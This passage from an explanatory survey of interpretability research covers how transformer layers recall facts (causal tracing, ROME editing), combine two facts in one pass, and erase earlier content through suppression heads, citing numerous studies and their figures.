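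Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, with a boundary near the midpoint, where neurons that promote particular next tokens first appear. Like Cheng and colleagues, they studied Pythia 6.9B, in which the high-dimensional phase spans the midpoint. They also studied some Qwen2.5 models, for which the three-phase scheme has no boundary near the midpoint either, though its procedure could not have found more than two boundaries.

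Lombardo and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, applying both lenses to the same hidden states. In the middle phase, the trained lens's top token came to match the model's final choice at about 56% of positions, compared with only 3 to 10% for the logit lens. The logit lens's match rate rose to between 30 and 50% in the last phase. These models therefore appear to settle most of their predictions before the last fifth of the network when read with the trained lens, but hardly any when read with the logit lens.

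## How layers retrieve a fact about a named thing

A readout at the last token of the prompt can show at which layer an answer becomes the most probable, but not where the model got it. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model has to get the fact from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) follows this prompt through GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, which gives " Seattle" a probability of 0.923. GPT-J splits the name into the tokens "The", " Space", " Need" and "le". Much of the research on factual recall concerns what happens at the last token of the name, which here is "le".

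### The MLP as a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP works like a memory with one entry per neuron. Without the offsets, the MLP formula becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key $k_i$ is a row of the input matrix $W_1$, and the value $v_i$ is a column of the output matrix $W_2$. These are not the keys and values of attention. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with its key, and the result determines how much of its value the MLP adds to the hidden state. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from this formula. In the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen models, the product of two comparisons sets this amount, but the output is still a weighted sum of values.

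To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Neurons in later layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

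Many neurons act together on ordinary text, so a neuron's strongest examples don't show what it does there. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. For at least 68% of inputs, the MLP's top word was not the top word of any single neuron's value vector. The formula therefore doesn't imply that one neuron holds "Space Needle, Seattle".

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out how to read a value as a list of words. Let $e_w$ be the unembedding vector of word $w$, and $m_i$ the activity of neuron $i$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, adding $m_i v_i$ to a hidden state $x$ gives

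$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

If $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 2 for " Seattle" and the activity is 1.5, the logit of " Seattle" rises by 3. Its odds against a word with $e_w \cdot v_i = 0$ grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Sorting the vocabulary by $e_w \cdot v_i$ shows which words the neuron promotes. For one neuron in GPT-2, the top words included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi".

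Annotators could assign 37% of the top words of GPT-2's value vectors to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors, so some of the patterns people see in such lists are accidental. Changing the neurons is a better test. Increasing the weight of just ten value vectors made GPT-2's text almost 50% less toxic.

The lists are least reliable in early layers, for the same reason the logit lens is. In the 2020 experiments, a value's top word in layers 1 to 10 almost never matched the word that followed its key's strongest example. In the upper layers, it matched in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance.

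### Restoring one hidden state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching, causal tracing, to find which hidden states matter for recalling a fact. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hides what the prompt is about. For GPT-J, this lowers the probability of " Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
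3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean hidden state of one token at one layer. The later layers then compute from this mixture.

The effect of that hidden state is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised the probability of " Seattle" to 0.462, it would recover half of the probability lost to the corruption.

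Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring late hidden states at the last token of the prompt had a large effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The other strong effect was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is "le" in the Space Needle prompt. Restoring that one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost.

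A hidden state contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so the researchers also restored the attention and MLP updates separately. Restoring a single update had almost no effect. When they restored the updates in ten neighbouring layers at once, the MLP updates at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, and the attention updates only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, the attention updates had a larger effect than the MLP updates.

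In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the last subject token but held the MLP updates there at their corrupted values. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring one from higher layers kept most of its effect. A clean early state therefore helps because the following MLPs process it, and this processing is mostly complete by the time the state reaches the higher layers.

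Sometimes the decisive subject token comes before the last one. GPT-2 XL relied on "Windows" to recall who makes Windows Media Player, and on "Mitsubishi" to recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters. As in other patching tests, a state with little effect may still contribute in a normal run.

### From the subject to the last token

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact reaches the end of the prompt. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. To block attention between two tokens, they set the attention score to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. Because information can also pass between the tokens in neighbouring layers, they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In a separate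 experiment, they set the updates from ten consecutive layers to zero.

| What the researchers blocked | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's attention to the subject, middle to upper layers | probability of the answer | up to 60% |
| Last token's attention to the other words, earlier layers | probability of the answer | 35–45% |
| Early MLP updates at the last subject token | share of words related to the subject | about 88% |
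| Attention updates at the last subject token | share of words related to the subject | less than 30% |

From these results, Geva and colleagues described recall as a three-step process. First, early MLPs enrich the hidden state of the last subject token. The researchers read that state through the unembedding and counted how many of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". At "le", we would expect words such as "Seattle" and "tower", even though the model has not yet processed "is in the city of". The measure counts related words, so it doesn't show that the model has retrieved any particular fact correctly.

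Next, information about the relation, here "is in the city of", reaches the last token. In the blocking experiments, it arrived before the information about the subject, whichever of the two came first in the prompt.

Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the answer from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the top word of at least one attention update at the last token was the model's final answer. The same was true of MLP updates in only 31.3% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%.

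The heads do more than copy the top word from the subject. When a head's layer produced the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the readout of the subject's own hidden state. Part of this gap may come from the readout, because the hidden state could encode "Seattle" along a direction that the unembedding does not read. But some heads also store associations in their weights. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly map one of the subject's tokens to the answer.

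This account puts more of the knowledge in the lowest MLPs and the attention heads than the one Meng and colleagues gave, in which middle-layer MLPs recall the fact and attention copies it. It also shows no extraction by attention for nearly a third of the prompts.

### Editing a fact

If a layer holds a fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME, that could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. They first record the neuron activities $k_*$ that the name produces at its last token in one MLP. They then search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer " Paris". Finally, they change the MLP's output matrix $W$ so that it maps one to the other:

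$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which neurons are usually active together, and including it limits the damage to other facts.

After GPT-2 XL was edited to hold false facts, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 96.4% of reworded prompts. In prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that the MLPs in these layers store the facts.

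Hase and colleagues tested whether the agreement between tracing and editing holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. If tracing showed where a fact was stored, edits should work best at the layers where restoration had the largest effect. But at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between restoration effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

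This result partly reflects ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last and left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the editing task used the same noised subject as the tracing experiment.

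Hase and colleagues think tracing can still show which hidden states carry information about a fact, though not which weights are best to change. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They doubted this explanation because they expected the order of layers to matter a great deal. Later experiments in which models tolerated swapped middle layers make the explanation more plausible. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit in one layer is little evidence of where the fact was originally stored.

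A ROME edit can show that a matrix is able to hold a new fact without showing that it held the old one, because any linear transformation can act as a memory that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used this property to apply ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, a language model without separate attention and MLP sublayers.

### Several routes to the same fact

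More recent work suggests that a fact about a name may not have a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that a name must pass through in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

On the Space Needle prompt, their method would first find the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. A layer passes this test if the answer is still " Seattle" when the name's hidden states from that layer are copied into all later layers. The method would then let only a few chosen layers process the real name. The layers in between would receive hidden states from a prompt about another landmark whose name has the same number of tokens. If the model still answers " Seattle", it did not need the skipped layers. The search repeatedly skips as many layers as it can until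 it reaches a state sufficient for the answer.

For most facts, the path ended in the early to middle layers, as the three-step account suggests. But it contained more than one layer and often skipped layers in between. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue to later layers, they usually found a second, longer and deeper path that also gave the right answer. These second paths show what the later layers can do when they receive an earlier state, but the unmodified model may not use these paths.

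Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the knowledge comes from elsewhere. The explanation fits both sets of results, but it makes it less useful to ask where a fact is stored, since several layers may each supply part of the fact.

### Differences between models

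Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early MLPs had strong effects at the last subject token, as in the earlier experiments. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention updates had a larger effect than restoring MLP updates.

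Choe and colleagues' second test did not confirm this. When they restored the hidden state but held the attention update at its corrupted value, the effect barely fell in the two Qwen-based models. They concluded that this test did not suppress attention enough. They then set the updates of five layers at a time to zero and measured how many subject-related words the model produced. By this measure, early attention again contributed more than the MLPs.

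The result does not necessarily mean that attention stores the facts in these models, because early attention also combines the tokens of a name. Without it, the hidden state at "le" would contain nothing about " Space" or " Need", and the MLPs could not identify the landmark. Removing attention would then prevent recall even if the MLPs held all the facts. Meng and colleagues had already seen the first attention layers play a larger role in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. The cause of the difference is also uncertain, because Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 share most of their layer design and may differ more in their training.

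Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, separated information about what a question asks for from the fact that answers it. They asked models which continent a country is in and examined the hidden state at the end of the question. In Qwen2.5 3B, they took the difference between the states for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the part that distinguished the continents. They also removed a direction associated with choosing between two items in a prompt. What remained gave a direction $r$ that indicated which country the question was about. They could reverse it by computing

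$$h' = h - 2\alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ is the state's position along $r$, measured from the midpoint between the two countries.

If later layers use this information about the request to look up the continent, reversing it should move their hidden states towards the other country's continent. Reversing it had this effect in a range of layers where the information about the continent was still forming. The request was also readable in earlier layers, but reversing it there did not have this effect. This supports the idea that the model first represents what to look up and then retrieves it.

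The order was less clear in other models. In Gemma, the two kinds of information partly overlapped in the middle layers, and Llama had no sustained range of layers where changing the request mattered. These comparisons used questions about two countries at once, for which the answer depended less on the request in later layers but still depended on the retrieved content. However, the direction fitted to a single pair of countries still had a late effect in Qwen, so the request could still affect the answer in later layers.

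### Other kinds of fact

Most of these experiments use short prompts with a one-word answer, and the original results come from the same dataset of simple relations. Meng and colleagues did not study numerical, spatial or logical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of fact. Wording can affect where the model retrieves even a simple fact. Hochman and colleagues cite evidence that when the relation follows the name, as in the Space Needle prompt, the model can also retrieve information at the relation's tokens and at the last token. Facts are also directional in these models, so after an edit to what follows "The Space Needle is in", a prompt asking for Seattle's best-known landmark can still produce the old answer.

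A model that writes out its reasoning does not have to retrieve the answer in a single pass. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) collected the related facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about a question, then put them in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The facts still helped the model answer. This may be because each additional fact gives the attention heads more enriched hidden states to draw on, but the experiment measured only the model's answers.

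## How layers combine two facts in one pass

Completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The prompt doesn't name Texas, so the model has to identify the state before it can look up the capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning can generate the word "Texas" and then use it as input. Otherwise, it has to find both facts in a single forward pass, which is one run through all its layers.

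### Why the order of the layers matters

Suppose the MLP in layer 20 writes "Texas" into the hidden state at the token "Dallas". Layers 1 to 20 have already done their work, so layer 21 is the first that can read the result. Its attention heads can copy "Texas" to the last token, "is", and the MLPs from layer 21 on can then look up the capital. (If an attention head writes the result instead, the MLP in the same layer can usually read it too.)

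If only layers 5 to 15 store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, "Texas" appears in the hidden state too late for the model to use that fact. Those layers have already run, and they don't run again in the same pass. The model would complete "The capital of Texas is" correctly and identify the state Dallas is in, but it would fail on the combined question.

Let $a$ be the layer that completes the first hop and $S$ the set of layers that can carry out the second. A single pass can combine the facts only if

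$$\text{there is a layer } b \in S \text{ with } b > a$$

With the capital stored in layers 5 to 15, a first hop that ends at layer 9 leaves six layers that can retrieve it, and one that ends at layer 15 leaves none. A chain of three facts needs three layers in the right order. A model can partly avoid this limit by storing the same fact at several depths, but that uses more of its weights.

Adding words to the prompt does not remove the limit. Layer 5 runs again for each new token, but its attention heads read only the hidden states that other tokens had when they entered layer 5, and none of those contains a result from layer 20. The model can get past the limit by writing " Texas" as output, because the word then enters the network as an embedding, which every layer can use.

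### Evidence for each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for both hops in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, an open database of facts. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the description of the bridge entity and recorded the log probability of that entity's first token. They then changed the description so that it referred to a different entity. For the Dallas prompt, this would mean checking whether " Texas" scores higher after "the state containing Dallas" than after "the state containing Oakland".

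At the best layer, the correct description gave the higher score in 71% of prompts in the 7B model and 78% in the 70B model, where chance is 50%. When the researchers changed the relation instead of the name, the figures were 63% and 76%.

The second test asked whether a stronger "Texas" makes the model treat the prompt more like "The capital of Texas is". If $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt and the simple one, their consistency is

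$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution predicts the other badly. The researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that raised the bridge entity's score fastest and checked whether $C$ rose. At the best layer it did so in 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. The larger model was better at identifying the bridge entity, but no better at using it.

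In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts. Sohee Yang and colleagues compare this with 25%, the rate expected if each test succeeded half the time by chance. But the tests' separate success rates peaked at 71% and 64%, so both would succeed on about 45% of prompts even if their successes were unrelated. The evidence that the model uses the result of one hop in the other therefore comes from the second test alone. That test measures only whether consistency rose, which could happen without any change in the answer.

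The averages also hide large differences between types of question. The 70B model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. For example, all three models did so on questions asking for the national anthem of the country led by a named president. Each test examined only one layer at a time and one position in the prompt, so the models may combine facts more often than the tests detected.

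### Copying late states into early layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the second hop fails because it starts too late. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata and studied six models. For each model, they compared queries it answered correctly with queries it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

The researchers used Patchscopes to identify which entity a hidden state encodes. The method inserts the state into another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". The inserted state replaces the placeholder's own, and the model then generates a description. If the model generated text about Texas after receiving the state from "Dallas", the researchers would count that state as encoding the bridge entity.

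The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable on correctly answered queries. The last two columns give the share of failures that the researchers could repair by copying hidden states back to earlier layers.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable at end of first hop | Answer readable at last token | Repaired at end of first hop | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
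| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable before the answer did, as the two-step account predicts. However, Patchscopes runs further layers on the copied state. If "Texas" is readable from layer 9, the state there is enough for the model to produce "Texas", but the further layers may do part of the computation.

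How information moves between the two positions is less certain. At the last token, the answer was readable at a slightly earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity in three of the models. In Llama 3 8B, the averages were layer 13.5 for the answer and 14.3 for the bridge entity. So the model may sometimes find "Austin" at an earlier token and copy it to the last token, instead of bringing "Texas" there and converting it.

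Timing only partly distinguishes successes from failures. When Llama 3 8B failed, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9, three layers later than when it succeeded. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

To repair failures, Biran and colleagues used a technique they call back-patching. They recorded a token's hidden state at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the recorded state in place of the same token's state at an earlier layer. The recorded state then passed through the layers in between a second time. In the example with layer 20, copying the state at "is" back to layer 5 could let layers 5 to 15 turn "Texas" into "Austin".

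Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the token. A failure counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers led to the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. With so many tries, some repairs may be luck, and any fixed pair of layers would probably repair far fewer. At the last token of Llama 2 13B, the method worked best when it copied states from upper layers into lower ones. This fits the idea that the lower layers hold knowledge that the upper ones lack. But back-patching also gives the model more layers of processing, which could help in some other way.

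Patchscopes found the correct answer at the last token in 33 to 65% of the cases the model answered wrongly. In some of these cases, the model may have completed the second hop and failed afterward. But the layers that run after Patchscopes copies a hidden state may also have completed the hop, much as happens in back-patching.

### The Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they couldn't interpret the model's neurons directly and built a replacement model instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in detail in *Circuit Tracing*.

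The replacement model replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can each write to several layers. The researchers call its 30 million units features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. For each prompt, they add an error term that makes up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLPs, and they keep the attention weights fixed at their values from the original model. They can then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones, which gives an attribution graph. Finally, they remove weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.

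In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", and features for "capital" promote a group of features that makes the model name a capital. Together, the "Texas" features and the capital group promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested these connections in the original model by setting the activations of feature groups to negative values. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while the capital group barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

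For the main test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those cases the substitute was not a US state.

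The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas". The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but it doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers suppressed one state and strengthened another at the same time.

Attribution graphs are computed with the attention weights fixed, so they can't show why a head moved information from one token to another, and they contain error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The change in the model's answer is stronger evidence than the agreement between graph and intervention, some of which is automatic because the method holds features at chosen values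 up to a certain layer.

### Picking up two instructions at different depths

The steps in a sequence can also be operations rather than facts. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models had to infer a two-part task from five examples and apply it to a new word. One task was to find a word's opposite and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The examples never showed the intermediate word "slow".

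The researchers blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. With the block in place from the start, the model had no information about the task, but when only the last layers were blocked, it answered normally. When the block started in between, the model often answered "slow", so it had picked up one instruction but not the other. As the block started at later layers, intermediate answers became rarer and final answers more common, and the two curves crossed in an X. The pattern appeared across the 15 tasks and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

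The logit lens showed a similar handover in models without any block. When the task was to give the name of a country's capital in lower case, the name with its usual capital letter ranked highest in the middle layers, and the lower-case version overtook it a few layers later.

Zhipeng Yang and colleagues also averaged the hidden states from a two-part task and inserted the average into prompts that asked for only one part and gave no examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered on average 66% of the improvement that real examples gave. For the task with opposites, it recovered 92% of the improvement for finding the opposite but only 24% for capitalisation, so the capitalisation instruction was harder to separate from the combined task.

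These results show that models pick up different instructions at different depths, but they do not always show that one step depends on the other. Capitalisation may come late simply because it concerns the form of the answer. In a test with realistic instructions, Qwen2.5 7B picked up the required output format mostly between layers 17 and 20, while its compliance with instructions on tone and content improved gradually. Zhipeng Yang and colleagues also note that they chose clearly different subtasks, which makes this pattern easier to see.

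### Ruling out memorised answers

Many texts mention Dallas and Austin together, so a model might answer correctly without representing Texas. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such cases with two shortened prompts. One left out the name, as in "The capital of the state is", and the other left out the relation, as in "The capital of Dallas is". If a model gave the right answer to either, they dropped the question for that model. This removes guesses based on an answer's popularity or on simple associations between names, but a model that has memorised the full sentence would still pass.

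Invented facts allow a stricter test. A researcher could train a model to state that a made-up person lives in Texas, then ask for the capital of that person's state. No training text links the person to Austin, so the model has to combine two facts to answer correctly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports such experiments on models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one but failed to combine two invented facts.

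Success with one invented fact is firm evidence that models can do two hops without a memorised answer. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning may store a new fact at only one depth, while a fact that occurs in thousands of texts may be available in many layers. If so, the limit on layer order would explain the failure, but the experiment did not examine the layers.

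A model's approach also varies with the type of question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studied questions such as the birth year of a book's author. The models sometimes represented the author before producing the year, and sometimes went from title to year with no readily detectable intermediate step. They tended to take the direct route when the same simple transformation could map each input's embedding to its answer's unembedding vector. Such a transformation needs no bridge entity, so a correct answer to this kind of question is weak evidence that a model can chain facts.

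### When a fact is stored only in the lower layers

Researchers can't control which facts a commercial model has seen together. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on invented data, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The data had 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. An eight-layer model learned all the single facts, but 5% of them never appeared in its two-hop training questions. The table shows the accuracy of this model and a modified version on new two-hop questions.

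| First fact in two-hop training? | Second fact in two-hop training? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | perfect | 100% |
| no | yes | improves late in training | 97% |
| yes | no | near chance | 97% |
| no | no | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use an isolated fact for the first hop but not for the second. The logit lens showed that the model had usually identified the bridge entity by layer 5, so the upper layers had to do the second hop. But for a question about a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to convert it into output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting one matrix to predict the final hidden state from the state at layer 5. Its predictions were almost perfect for single facts and much less accurate for two-hop questions. Training had therefore never taught the upper layers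 to look up the isolated facts.

Two changes largely fixed the problem. The first was to train the upper layers on the isolated facts, in the form of hidden states, which raised accuracy without adding any two-hop questions to the training data. The second, the looped model in the table, gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so any fact stored in those weights was also available for the second hop. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a looped model reached 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

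Looping also changed how the model represented the bridge entity. In the standard model, the layer 5 state that encoded the entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer 1 state produced when the entity's name appeared as a word. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Lower layers can use a late result only if it is encoded in a form they can process. This suggests that back-patching may sometimes fail in ordinary models even if the lower layers store the missing fact.

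Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the limit most clearly, but their main model is tiny and was trained on artificial data. Large models train on many facts in many combinations, so their upper layers may learn more of those facts.

### How far newer models get

Missing knowledge in the upper layers can't be the only obstacle, because some models have barely learned to link two facts even when the prompt states both. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt gave the birth years of three people, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

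The best commercial models do much better. In a post from early 2026, the AI safety group Redwood Research reported tests of models on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

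A two-hop question requires one connection between facts, and a three-hop question requires two. If a model knew all the facts and made each connection with the same independent chance of success, its three-hop score would be the square of its two-hop score. That gives 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 10% for Opus 4, slightly above the measured scores. The second connection therefore seems only a little harder than the first, with no sign that these models abruptly run out of layers at three hops.

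## Layers that remove what earlier layers wrote

When a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the direction for "Texas" can stay in the hidden state after later layers have used it to find the capital. It may then raise the score of " Texas", the wrong answer. A layer can only add to the hidden state, so it can remove this direction only by adding its negative.

Another reason to delete information is that the hidden state has limited room. Features share its dimensions, so a feature that no later layer needs can still distort how later layers read other features. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some attention heads and MLPs clear old content to free up room.

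### Deletion by addition

Take a head that reads the direction $\phi$, a vector of length 1, and writes back −0.8 of what it finds:

$$h' = h - 0.8\,(\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$$

If the feature has strength 5, the head writes −4 along $\phi$ and leaves 1. If the strength is 10, the head writes −8 and leaves 2, and if the feature is absent, the head writes nothing. Features at right angles to $\phi$ keep their values.

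Two heads that each remove 80% of a feature would leave 4% of it (0.2 × 0.2) if they were in successive layers. If they were in the same layer and the feature started at 5, both would read 5 and write −4, leaving the feature at −3, because neither head's input includes the other's output. Heads in the same layer therefore have to split the removal between them to avoid overshooting.

The head also reads a normalised copy of the hidden state. If other features double the vector's length, the feature is half as large in that copy, and a head that normally removes 80% of the feature removes only 40%.

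### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found several heads sharing a removal in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and 512 dimensions. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in a later hidden state $a$:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio for L0H2, a head in the first layer, was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 in the third layer's attention sublayer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together, those six typically removed 90.7% of what L0H2 had written.

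The researchers tested whether these six heads respond to L0H2 by subtracting its output from the vectors that the heads use to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depends on what L0H2 wrote. The experiments don't show whether the layers in between use this output before the later heads remove it.

The removal causes problems for direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into contributions from individual components. If L0H2 adds 1 to a token's score and the six erasing heads subtract 0.9, the terms correctly add up to 0.1, but L0H2's term alone overstates its surviving effect tenfold. On real text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

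Janiak and colleagues built prompts that expose the error. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L predicts " bottom", and direct logit attribution attributes part of this prediction to L0H2. They then replaced L0H2's input with inputs from 300 unrelated texts. Its apparent contribution stayed the same, so L0H2 was not using the prompt to choose between top and bottom. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the other heads they tested. The study covers only one erased head in one small model, but it shows that a large direct contribution is not enough to explain a prediction.

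### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7, a head in the second-to-last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and found that it mainly lowers the scores of words the model is about to copy from earlier in the text.

In "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict " love" again, although the correct word is " war". The hidden state at "and" therefore has a component along the unembedding vector of " love". L10H7 turns this component into a query that matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends to that token. It then writes roughly the negative of the unembedding vector of " love" at the position of "and". This lowers the logit of " love" and leaves more probability for " war".

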